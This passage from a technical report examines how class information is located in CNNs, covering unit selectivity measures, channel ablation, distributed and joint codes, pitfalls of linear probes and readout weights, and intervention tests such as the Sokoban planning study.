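Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, applied several measures to the same units. They ran about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs through AlexNet and kept the 721,536 it classified correctly. One unit in the first fully connected layer seemed to detect monarch butterflies, of which there were 1,241 photographs.

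| Measure | Result for this unit |
|---|---|
| Monarchs among the 60 photographs with the highest activations | 59 |
| Selectivity index | 0.92 |
| Share of all monarchs that are among those 60 | 5% |
| Share of all monarchs that leave the unit at zero | 5.8% |
| Share of photographs above the best threshold that aren't monarchs | Over 99% |

The unit looks like a nearly perfect detector in the first two rows and a poor one in the others. Gale and colleagues conclude that it isn't a butterfly detector, but two of their figures are weaker evidence for this than they appear. Sixty photographs can include at most 4.8% of 1,241 monarchs, so a perfect detector would score no higher in the third row. The last row mostly reflects how rare monarchs are. If a unit rejected 90% of all other photographs, the remaining 10% would still outnumber the monarchs by 58 to 1.

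A fairer test measures what proportion of a class's photographs activate a unit more than any photograph outside the class. For the best unit Gale and colleagues found, another monarch unit, the proportion was only 8%. This test is strict, since one odd photograph among 720,000 can greatly lower the score, but the results were similar when they allowed 5% of the photographs above the threshold to come from other classes.

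The selectivity index has different weaknesses. A unit that responds to only one photograph gets a perfect score of 1 for that photograph's class. A unit that responds strongly to everything, but always slightly more to one class, can get 0.06, although a threshold would separate that class perfectly. One real unit scored 0.81 for both "maypole" and "chainsaw", but the most common class among the photographs that activated it most strongly was "orangutan", which made up 14% of them.

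Much of the disagreement comes from using two different measures. Zhou and colleagues' precision is the probability that an image shows the concept, given that the channel responds very strongly, while a hit rate is the probability that the channel responds, given that the image shows the concept. The monarch unit has high precision but a low hit rate. Finding where the network holds an object's class requires both measures, because a channel that doesn't respond to most butterflies can't be the only one that identifies them.

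The studies also differed in which concepts a unit could be credited with detecting. The workers could choose any theme after seeing the images, while Gale and colleagues tested each unit only against the network's own classes. A channel that responded perfectly to wheels would pass the first test and fail the second, because cars, buses and bicycles all have wheels. Gale and colleagues accept that their monarch unit probably responds to some feature common in monarchs, and that it is partly a matter of terminology how selective a unit must be to count as an object detector.

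Their evidence for object detectors is weakest in the last convolutional layer, which still has a spatial grid. The highest precision there was 0.77, while the near-perfect scores came from the fully connected layers. They also examined the channels that Network Dissection had rated highest for buses in three other networks. On average, images of buses activated these channels roughly three to ten times as strongly as other images did. But among the 100 images that activated each channel most strongly, none showed buses for one channel, 27 did for another and about half did for the third.

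In a separate experiment, an image generator created pictures that strongly activated each unit, and people judged whether a unit's pictures had an object, animal or place in common. At least 80% of viewers said yes for 59% of the output units but for only 4% of the channels in the last convolutional layer. Viewers had to answer no if the pictures shared only a colour, shape or texture, so a channel with a clear but simpler meaning would not have counted.

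### Removing one channel at a time

Removing a channel tests whether the network uses it, whatever it appears to detect. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* compares each channel's selectivity with the damage done by setting that channel alone to zero. In an 11-layer CNN trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in 10 classes, removing more selective channels tended to do less damage (a rank correlation of −0.43), mostly because of the early layers. Selectivity didn't predict the damage in the later layers of that CNN or in a ResNet-50.

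The researchers suggested that highly selective channels might even harm a network's performance, but they had measured damage across all classes together. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) repeated the test for each class separately, using AlexNet and ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet and on 365 kinds of scene.

In the AlexNet trained on scenes, removing a channel that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a channel for waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half of the channels in the last convolutional layer, removing the channel lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points, although no removal lowered overall accuracy by as much as one point.

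The results are compatible because damage to a few classes barely changes an average over 365. A 23-point fall in one class lowers the average by only 0.06 points. Removing selective channels caused larger drops in the worst-affected class, even though selectivity was a poor guide to the overall damage.

Picking the worst-affected of 365 classes could make a random fluctuation look like specialisation. To check this, Zhou and colleagues rotated the activation space so that each new axis was a random mixture of channels, set one axis to zero, and rotated back. In both AlexNet and ResNet-18, the worst-affected class lost less accuracy than when they removed a real channel. They also trained a simple classifier to predict the worst-affected class from each channel's responses to labelled concepts. It was right for 39% of the channels in networks it wasn't trained on, compared with about 0.3%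 for random guessing.

Still, most classes could be recognized without their most important channel. Zhou and colleagues then removed channels one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal most reduced a given class's accuracy. Removing five channels lowered the class's accuracy by 28% on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40%. Removing random channels had almost no effect. Agrawal and colleagues similarly found that a typical class needed 10 channels to reach half of its full score. In these older networks, each class seems to depend most on about ten channels, with smaller contributions from many more.

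*Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) describes a similar mixture, in which some units matter for most classes, some for specific classes and some for none.

Training also affects how concentrated the code is. Dropout switches off random channels during training, so the network can't rely on any single one. When Zhou and colleagues applied it to half of the channels in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, removing one channel afterwards did much less damage to the worst-affected class. Overall accuracy was 2% lower, and Network Dissection found far fewer interpretable channels. Batch normalisation, which rescales each channel using its mean and spread over a group of training images, also made the code less concentrated. ResNet-50 uses batch normalisation throughout and AlexNet does not, so the AlexNet results may overstate how much a class in ResNet-50 depends on a few channels.

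Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, rewarded or penalised selectivity during training. Reducing selectivity raised the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on small ImageNet pictures by over 2%. In a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, they cut it by a factor of 2.5 without losing accuracy, and almost to zero with a loss of about 2%. Increasing selectivity lowered accuracy in every network they tried.

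A CNN can therefore classify images well with almost no class-selective channels, though an ordinary CNN may still use the ones it has. The channels in the less selective networks may also have detected clear features, since a channel for fur or wheels can be very specific and still respond to many classes.

### A concept as a combination of channels

ResNet-50 computes its score for "dog" from a weighted sum of channels. If the axes were rotated so that the first pointed in the direction of those weights, the first coordinate alone would give the score, apart from a scale factor and an added constant. Rotating the activations and the output weights together changes none of the 1,000 class scores, so the output layer gives no reason to prefer the original channels as axes.

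In the earlier layers, a ReLU acts on each channel separately, which may be why real channels were more specialised than random mixtures of channels in Zhou and colleagues' test. But a concept can still lie in a direction that combines channels, as the patterns found by non-negative factorisation do.

A researcher with a mask showing which cells contain an object can fit such a direction directly. If h_i is the vector in cell i, the task is to find weights v and a constant c for which

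σ(v · h_i + c)

is close to 1 in the object's cells and close to 0 elsewhere. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The weights in v then form a concept vector. The usual approach fits one vector to all the photographs of a concept.

Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade, who introduced Local Concept Embeddings in 2023, instead fit a separate vector for each photograph and study how the vectors are distributed. Clusters can reveal sub-concepts, such as near and distant cars, and overlapping clusters can reveal concepts that the network confuses, such as buses and trucks. They report that the assumption of one vector per concept often fails. So there may be no single set of channels, even a large one, that represents all cars in the same way.

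A good fit to one photograph is weak evidence, because ResNet-50's last feature map has only 49 cells and v has 2,048 weights. If the 49 cell vectors are linearly independent, every mask, even a random one, has some v that matches it. The evidence has to come from fitted values of v that agree across photographs, or that still locate the object in photographs not used to fit them.

*Local vs distributed representations* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people better understand individual neurons or features that each combine many neurons in a layer. In three experiments with 560 participants in total, people found the combined features easier to interpret, especially in the deepest layers. The combined features also contributed more to the network's decisions.

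This supports using combinations of channels to explain a network, but it doesn't show how many channels hold a class. A method that searches for clear patterns may find patterns that people recognise easily even if the network has good channels for related features. How well people understand a single channel also depends on how the researcher displays it.

### Clear channels can still form a joint code

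In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that poor tools and fixable design problems had made channels look far more muddled than they are. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped establish the opposite view, that a network with too few neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same ones (superposition).

Cammarata originally found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1 (called GoogLeNet elsewhere in this report). After changes to the architecture that kept the size and training data the same, 99% to 100% of them were easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. The smaller ones had neurons for broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, rather than for arbitrary mixtures.

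雷峰网's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese news report on the essay, describes two of its examples. In the first, a famous neuron that had seemed to respond to both cat faces and the fronts of cars turned out to respond to V shapes, including foxes' pointed faces and jets of water. Round shapes suppressed it. In the second, Cammarata cut a layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network. All 10 were still interpretable, but each responded to more features. One neuron for curves and rings replaced ten that had each responded to curves at a particular angle.

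These findings are about whether a channel has one meaning, which is a separate question from how many channels a class needs. In the toy code, channel A could mean "pet" and channel B "member of the dog family". Each channel would then have one clear meaning, but neither alone would be enough to identify a dog. Similarly, a neuron that responds to V shapes is easy to describe, but its response is not nearly enough to identify a cat.

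Recent work on language models also separates what a single neuron represents from how many neurons hold a fact. In a preliminary audit of one language model, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neurons have one main job when positive and negative activations are counted separately. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what each neuron adds to a language model's output, and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. But they usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong. Those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact, so the fact was spread over many individually interpretable neurons.

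The number of neurons in use can also be large even when their share is small. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a language model's expert layers to zero at each step, which raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same limit on error to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed to meet that limit fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but their number rose about twentyfold.

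These results may not hold for ResNet-50. Cammarata's figure of 99% to 100% is for a modified network, and the neurons in a language model's hidden layers play a different role from the channels entering a CNN's pooling step. The corresponding count would be easy to make in ResNet-50 because each channel adds a separate term to a class score. One could set the channels that contribute least to the lead of "dog" over "cat" to zero, check that "dog" still beats all the other classes, and record how many channels must be kept.

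The count would need to cover many photographs of each class. Tigges and colleagues chose which neurons to keep separately for each input, while Agrawal and colleagues used a fixed set for each class. If 20 channels were enough for any one dog photograph but the set differed between photographs, the class could depend on hundreds of channels.

To show that those channels are also clear detectors, researchers would have to describe what each one responds to in one set of photographs, then use that description to predict its activity on another set, counting both missed objects and false alarms. Random mixtures of channels would have to do worse on the same test.

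## How far can a linear readout be trusted to say where information is?

Agrawal and colleagues counted channels by ranking them according to a classifier's weights. This works only if a large weight marks a channel that carries information about the class. Researchers often make the same assumption about cells when they use a readout to find an object in the grid. But training sets the weights to predict the class well, which can require a large weight on a cell that carries no information about the object.

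A linear readout can give a location in three ways:

| Method | What the researcher trains | What counts as the location |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | One readout on the whole feature map, with a weight for every channel at every cell | Cells with large weights |
| Regional accuracy | A separate probe on each cell or group of cells | Cells whose probes predict the class well |
| Transfer | A readout on pooled vectors, such as the network's own output layer | Cells where this readout gives the right class |

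Raghu and colleagues used regional accuracy when they trained a probe for every position, and Karjauv used transfer to score single cells.

### Three small codes that mislead a readout

Suppose two cells hold one number each, x₁ and x₂. Let s indicate whether the photograph contains a dog, and let n measure something unrelated to dogs that varies between photographs, such as brightness.

| Code | x₁ | x₂ | Best weights | Covariance with s | Accuracy from x₁ alone | Accuracy from x₂ alone | Linear accuracy from both |
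|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared noise | s + n | n | 1, −1 | 1, 0 | 63% | 50% | 100% |
| Copies | s | s | Any pair that adds up to 1 | 1, 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Exclusive or (XOR) | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | None separate the classes | 0, 0 | 50% | 50% | 75% at most |

In the first two codes, s is 1 when a dog is present and −1 when there is no dog, and the two cases are equally common. The other variable, n, follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3. In the XOR code, a dog is present when exactly one of the two numbers is 1, and all four combinations are equally common.

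If cell x₁ contains the dog signal s plus noise n, and cell x₂ contains only n, the readout x₁ − x₂ cancels the noise and leaves s. Its two weights are equally large, so a map of them marks both cells, although x₂ alone carries no information about dogs. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) give this example for brain recordings, with a heartbeat as the noise, in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. They warn that a surgeon who relied on such weights could cut the wrong tissue. In another of their examples, the best classifier gives the uninformative channel twice the weight of the informative one.

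Their correction turns the weights into a pattern, which shows how each activation varies with the readout's output. For a readout ŝ = w · x, the pattern is:

a = Σw / Var(ŝ)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, which records how much each one varies and how much each pair varies together. In the shared-noise code, s has variance 1 and n has variance 9, so x₁ has variance 10, x₂ has variance 9, and their covariance is 9. Multiplying this matrix by the weights 1 and −1 gives 10 − 9 = 1 for the first cell and 9 − 9 = 0 for the second. The output has variance 1, so the pattern is (1, 0), which correctly marks only the first cell.

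Haufe and colleagues tested the correction on a simulated 8 × 8 grid of sensors. The signal was in the upper-left and lower-left corners, and a stronger distractor was in the upper-left and upper-right corners. Classifiers consistently put large weights on the upper right, where there was no signal. Without a penalty on large weights (regularisation), the correlation between the weights and the true signal pattern was 0.44. With two common penalties, it was 0.65 and 0.76. The correction raised it to between 0.96 and 0.99 in all three cases.

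Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, applied the same idea to CNNs. For a yes-or-no label, the pattern is the mean activation on images with the concept minus the mean activation on images without it. They made pairs of images that differed only in one concept, such as a timestamp added to a photograph of skin, so the change in activations gave the true direction. In every convolutional layer of VGG-16, the patterns were closer to this direction than a classifier's weights were, although the weights separated the two kinds of image better.

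A pattern shows which activations vary with the readout's output, but not which ones a readout depends on. In the shared-noise code, the second cell has a pattern value of zero, yet removing it lowers the best accuracy from 100% to 63%. If a later layer in a network computes x₁ − x₂, ablating the second cell will impair that computation even though the cell contains no information about the dog.

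Regional accuracy ranks these two cells correctly but makes the first look like a poor source of information. Brain researchers measure regional accuracy with "searchlight" analysis, which trains a classifier on one small volume of tissue at a time. Haufe and colleagues accept the resulting accuracies, but not the weights of a classifier trained on the whole brain, as evidence that a region contains information.

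The copies create a different problem, because the data can't determine how to divide the weight between them. Weights of 1 and 0, 0.5 and 0.5, or 10 and −9 all give the same predictions. A penalty on the squares of the weights selects 0.5 and 0.5. A penalty on their absolute sizes is the same for 0.5 and 0.5 as for 1 and 0, so the result depends on details of the software. If the second copy is 1% larger, this penalty gives it all the weight, because it can produce the same predictions with a slightly smaller weight. The apparent location of the dog therefore depends on the penalty and on an arbitrary scale. The pattern and regional accuracy both correctly show that each cell holds the answer.

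No linear method can recover the XOR code in full. A readout that reports a dog when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + c is positive would have to meet four conditions:

| x₁, x₂ | Dog? | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | No | c < 0 |
| 1, 0 | Yes | w₁ + c > 0 |
| 0, 1 | Yes | w₂ + c > 0 |
| 1, 1 | No | w₁ + w₂ + c < 0 |

Adding the two "yes" conditions makes w₁ + w₂ + 2c positive, while adding the two "no" conditions makes it negative. The conditions therefore contradict each other. Yet the information is complete, and two ReLUs can recover it:

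s = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2 × ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

This is an extreme case of joint storage. Neither cell alone predicts the dog better than chance, so regional accuracy is at chance. Both covariances with s are zero, so the pattern is zero too. A failed linear probe is therefore weak evidence that a region lacks the class.

### Enough channels can fit any labels

A linear probe can also succeed without finding anything meaningful. A readout of C channels has C weights and a constant, which makes C + 1 adjustable numbers. Each training example adds one equation for them to satisfy:

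w · h_i + c = y_i

A solution exists for any labels y_i, including random ones, if there are at most C + 1 examples and none of these equations' left-hand sides is a linear combination of the others. With two channels, a straight line can separate three points according to any two-class labelling, as long as the points don't all lie on one line. Adding a fourth point can make this impossible, as in the XOR code.

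The limit is 2,049 photographs for a readout of ResNet-50's 2,048 channel averages, and 100,353 for a readout with a separate weight for every channel at every cell. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained such readouts on only 100 photographs per concept, and all 148 concepts were perfectly separable in the training data. Perfect separation was guaranteed if the activations were in general position, so it is not evidence about the concepts.

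Testing on new photographs removes the most obvious form of this problem, but a probe can still do well by memorising if the same items recur in the training and test data. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this for probes that read parts of speech from a language model's activations. Their control task gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so the probe could predict the tag only by recognising the word and remembering which tag it had.

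| Probe | Accuracy on parts of speech | Accuracy on random tags | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Hewitt and Liang call the difference selectivity, but it is unrelated to the selectivity of a channel. The probe with 1,000 hidden units learned arbitrary tags almost as well as real ones, so we can infer little from its high accuracy about how the language model represents grammar.

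The control can also reverse the ranking of two places in a network. Probes were slightly more accurate on the language model's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), but the difference from the control was larger on the second layer (31.4 points, compared with 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes may have scored higher on the first layer because individual words are easier to identify there. A bright region in a map of probe accuracy could have a similar explanation.

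The random labels in a control task need to belong to something that recurs, such as a class, because no probe could predict labels assigned at random to each new photograph. For example, to test whether a region distinguishes animals from vehicles, one could divide the individual classes at random into two groups, matching the sizes of the animal and vehicle groups, and train a probe to tell them apart. A probe that does equally well on both tasks may have only memorized which classes belong to which group.

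*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need a baseline but objects to using the control task as one. It points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same tag in the control task. The best model for the control task therefore just memorises each word's tag, so the two tasks may differ in more than whether the labels are meaningful.

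One set of random labels is also not enough, because control scores vary. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026), a paper on language models, uses both random labels and random directions, and compares results with the spread of each control's scores.

In photographs, a probe for "building" that detects only sky would still be much more accurate than a probe trained on random labels, because sky predicts buildings. A large gap between these accuracies (high selectivity) is therefore weaker evidence that the activations encode the target property than the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) suggests.

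### What a probe learns from the scene

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested how much this matters in ResNet-50. They used the first of the three blocks that produce its 7 × 7 grid, and object labels such as "horse", "car" and "building". For each object, they trained a standard probe on 50 photographs with the object and 50 without. They then trained a second probe without using any photographs of the object:

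1. Collect 50 photographs that don't contain a horse but that the standard probe labels "horse".
2. Train a new probe to separate these false alarms from other photographs without horses.
3. Test the new probe on whether it can separate photographs with and without horses.

The new probes were right 74% of the time on average across the 148 objects, compared with 81% for the standard probes and 50% for guessing. The two probes' weights also had similar directions, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.62, where 1 means identical. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that standard probes rely heavily on features that merely accompany the object.

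The experiment doesn't quite show this, because the new probe was trained on photographs selected using the standard probe, which makes some similarity between the two inevitable. Also, a photograph that causes a false alarm for "horse" could show a cow, whose legs and body would be a reasonable clue to a horse and not part of the background.

In a more direct test, the researchers replaced the background of each photograph with a random image that didn't contain the object, and measured how much of the positive evidence came from cells on the object. They compared standard probes with the difference-of-means patterns of Pahde and colleagues and with probes trained to match the object's outline.

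| Probe | Accuracy, original background | Accuracy, random background | Positive evidence on the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, separate weights per cell | 82.9% | 55.1% | 16.1% |
| Standard, pooled | 84.8% | 57.1% | 18.6% |
| Difference of means, separate weights per cell | 80.4% | 53.5% | 14.3% |
| Difference of means, pooled | 82.3% | 53.9% | 15.5% |
| Trained on outlines, separate weights per cell | 63.3% | 59.0% | 23.1% |
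| Trained on outlines, pooled | 72.8% | 60.7% | 22.5% |

With a random background, the standard probes were only slightly better than guessing. The probes trained on outlines lost much less accuracy on the same kind of images, so the standard probes must have depended more on the background. Part of the standard probes' drop may still come from the image editing, since an object on an unsuitable background could be harder for ResNet-50 itself to recognise.

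The difference-of-means probes did worst on random backgrounds. The correction by Haufe and colleagues removes distractors that are unrelated to the class, but grass is related to horses, so it stays in the pattern. The correction can show that a cell's activity varies with the class, but not whether the horse or the field causes the variation.

The maps for "building" show how this can produce a false location. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues made them by multiplying each activation by its weight, adding up the products in each cell, and dividing the probe's constant equally among the cells. Many of the maps were brightest in an upper corner of the photograph. The researchers suspect that the probe used sky there to detect whether the photograph was taken outdoors. Because a sky detector should respond to the whole sky, they also suspect that zero-padding contributed by giving cells near the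 edge information about their position.

Pooling the activations before training the probe greatly reduced this reliance on the corner. A pooled probe has one weight per channel, so it can't give a channel extra weight in one corner. For buildings, the pooled probe's map matched the object much better. Some of the corner pattern remained, which suggests that some channels already respond differently near the edge.

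*Explaining Explainability* (2024) also finds that a concept's vector can depend on position, and gives a way to detect this. It adds that vectors for the same concept can be inconsistent between layers, so a location found in one layer may not hold in the next.

### A readout trained on averages can misread a cell

Applying a pooled readout to single cells avoids training new weights for each position. But the readout was trained only on averages, in which activations from different cells can cancel.

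In a variant of the shared-noise code, the two numbers are in separate channels. Channel A holds s + n in cell 1 and zero in cell 2. Channel B holds zero in cell 1 and n in cell 2. The weights are 1 for A and −1 for B.

| Photograph | Score of cell 1 | Score of cell 2 | Score of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No dog, n = 5 | 4 | −5 | −0.5 |
| Dog, n = −5 | −4 | 5 | 0.5 |

The average has the right sign in both photographs, but the cell scores don't identify what each cell contains. In the photograph without a dog, cell 1 seems to contain one. In the photograph with a dog, the positive score comes from cell 2, which holds only noise. The cell scores still add up correctly as contributions to the class score.

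Training on whole photographs does not prevent this. Karjauv compares it to multiple-instance learning, in which each label belongs to a bag of items and the individual items have no labels. In a network like ResNet-50, the training loss for a photograph depends only on the averages of the cell scores, so any arrangement of scores with the same averages gives the same loss.

The output layer may therefore fail on a single cell even when another readout could recover the class from it. This could partly explain why Karjauv found the right class in so few of ResNet-50's object cells. A readout trained on single cells would avoid the problem if it used object outlines as labels and the same weights at every position.

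### The best units to decode are not always the ones that matter

Even a probe that reads the object itself may use activations that the network ignores. Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, compared probes with ablation in AlexNet, VGG-16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet-101. They tested 50 ImageNet classes in AlexNet and eight in each of the other networks. For each class and layer, they did the following:

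1. Measure each unit's mean activation for the class and for a random selection of other classes.
2. Calculate the difference between the two means (selectivity) and the unit's overall level of activity (magnitude).
3. Divide the units into four equal strips by selectivity, then divide each strip into four by magnitude. This gives 16 groups of equal size.
4. Train a linear probe on each group to predict the class.
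5. Set each group to zero in turn and record how many places the correct class falls in the network's ranking of all classes.

Probes did best on groups of units that responded much more to the target class than to other classes, and on groups that responded much less to it. Groups of the second kind are useful because a probe can identify a class from a lack of response, as when a unit responds to everything except dogs.

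By contrast, removing the units selective against the class, by setting them to zero, had no effect on the network's ability to identify it. In all four networks, removing the group that was both most selective for the class and most active lowered the class's rank the most. In AlexNet, removing this group from the third convolutional layer moved "bookcase" down by nearly 300 places, while "junco", a kind of bird, never fell by more than 60 in any layer. In ResNet-101 and MobileNetV2, removing some other groups also had large effects.

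Hayne and colleagues conclude that what a probe can decode is only weakly related to what the network uses. They suggest that probes are still somewhat useful because the units probes pick out overlap with the important ones.

However, part of this result may come from the choice to set units to zero. Suppose one unit has a value of 3 for dogs and 0 for everything else, and another has a value of 0 for dogs and 3 for everything else. Either unit identifies dogs perfectly. On a dog photograph, setting the first unit to zero changes its value by 3, but setting the second to zero changes nothing. The network could depend heavily on the second unit being 0 to rule out other classes, and this test would miss that dependence, whereas setting the unit to 3 would reveal it.

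The same bias favours the group with the largest effect. If magnitude is the average of a unit's two means, and selectivity is the difference between them, then:

mean activation for the class = magnitude + selectivity / 2

The group highest in both therefore has roughly the highest activations on photographs of the class, so setting it to zero changes the feature map most. Replacing each group's activations with those from photographs of other classes would be a fairer comparison, because it would also change the units that are normally inactive.

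The experiment removes one group at a time, so it can miss information that another group duplicates. Hayne and colleagues also note that they chose the number of groups by hand and that group sizes differ between layers, which makes layers hard to compare. But their results still show that a ranking by probe accuracy can't replace a test of what the network uses.

### When linear readability is good evidence

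Linear probes are convenient, but a better reason to use them is that they test whether a single unit in the next layer, with suitable inputs, could pick up the information. Haufe and colleagues mention that a weighted sum resembles the way neurons combine their inputs, and each unit in the next layer of a CNN starts by computing such a sum.

This argument is strongest just before the output layer. If ResNet-50's channel averages encoded dogs with an XOR code, a linear probe would miss it, but so would the output layer, which is also linear. The probe's limitation is therefore an advantage if we want to know what information ResNet-50 can still use at that point. In earlier layers, the ReLUs that follow could decode an XOR code, so a failed linear probe is weaker evidence that the network can't use the information.

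The network's next step may not use the information a probe can read. In ResNet-50, one can calculate this from the weights. Adding v to the pooled vector changes a class's score by w · v, where v is the probe's direction and w is the output layer's weights for that class. If w · v is the same for all classes, adding v doesn't change the network's probabilities.

In most other places, researchers have to change the activations and run the network. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) did this in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* with a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8 × 8 board. The network has three convolutional layers with memory, and each keeps an 8 × 8 grid with 32 channels, so each cell naturally corresponds to a square on the board.

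They trained probes to predict, for each square, whether the player would later step onto it and from which direction, and whether the player would push a box off it and in which direction. These labels depend on future moves, so the current board doesn't show them directly. As a baseline, they trained the same kinds of probe on the board itself.

Probes on the network's activations did far better than the baseline. Giving a probe the surrounding 3 × 3 patch instead of one cell improved the baseline considerably but hardly helped the probes on activations. Bush and colleagues conclude that the network stores the plan for a square in the matching cell rather than across adjacent cells.

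This last step has a gap, because adding neighbouring cells would also fail to improve the probe if they held copies of the square's plan. To rule this out, one would have to try to predict the plan for one square using only the cells of other squares.

Their intervention is stronger evidence. They built 200 levels in which the player could take a short or a long route, and another 200 in which a box could. The network normally chose the short route. To change its plan, they added a probe's weight vector for "never" to the cells along the short route, and a vector for the appropriate direction to the cell at the start of the long one. An attempt succeeded if the network then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they also added random vectors of similar length.

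| Layer | Player's route, probe vectors | Player's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors often succeeded too, though their results for the player's route had standard deviations above 30 percentage points. Disturbing the cells on the short route is evidently sometimes enough to make the network avoid it. But the probe vectors did much better in every layer. In the researchers' examples, the plan they decoded from the activations also switched to the long route. The probes had therefore found directions that the network uses, not just ones that predict its moves.

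The result doesn't carry over directly to image classifiers. In Sokoban, each square has its own label and a move affects only nearby squares, so storing plans square by square makes sense. A photograph of a dog has a single label, and the classifier's last feature map is much coarser than the photograph.

Researchers also couldn't use the intervention to locate information in ResNet-50's last feature map, because adding v to any one of the 49 cells changes the class score by the same amount, (w · v) / 49. They would have to intervene in an earlier layer.

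### Checks before calling a region the store of a class

A researcher who suspects that a region of the grid stores the class "dog" could run these checks in order:

1. Choose the region using one set of photographs and run the remaining checks on another. With 49 cells and a false-alarm rate of 5%, two or three cells would pass a test by chance.
2. Train a linear probe on the region alone and test it on new photographs. Compare its accuracy with that of other regions of the same size and with the spread of scores from several random-label controls. Pool the cells or share weights between them if their arrangement shouldn't matter.
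3. If the linear probe fails, try a nonlinear one with the same controls. If only the nonlinear probe succeeds, the class is present but not linearly readable.
4. Swap the dog for a cat on the same background, then keep the dog and change the background. The readout should follow the animal both times.
5. Train new probes on the rest of the layer, both as a whole and in small regions. If the animal swap also changes their answers correctly, the class is stored elsewhere too.
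6. Copy the region's activations from the cat photograph into the run on the dog photograph and compute the rest of the network. The scores should move from "dog" towards "cat", and by more than after copying other regions of the same size or making random changes of the same strength.
7. Repeat the copying with pairs and larger groups of regions, to look for redundant and joint storage.

A region that passes every check except the fifth holds class information that the network uses, but that information is also stored elsewhere.
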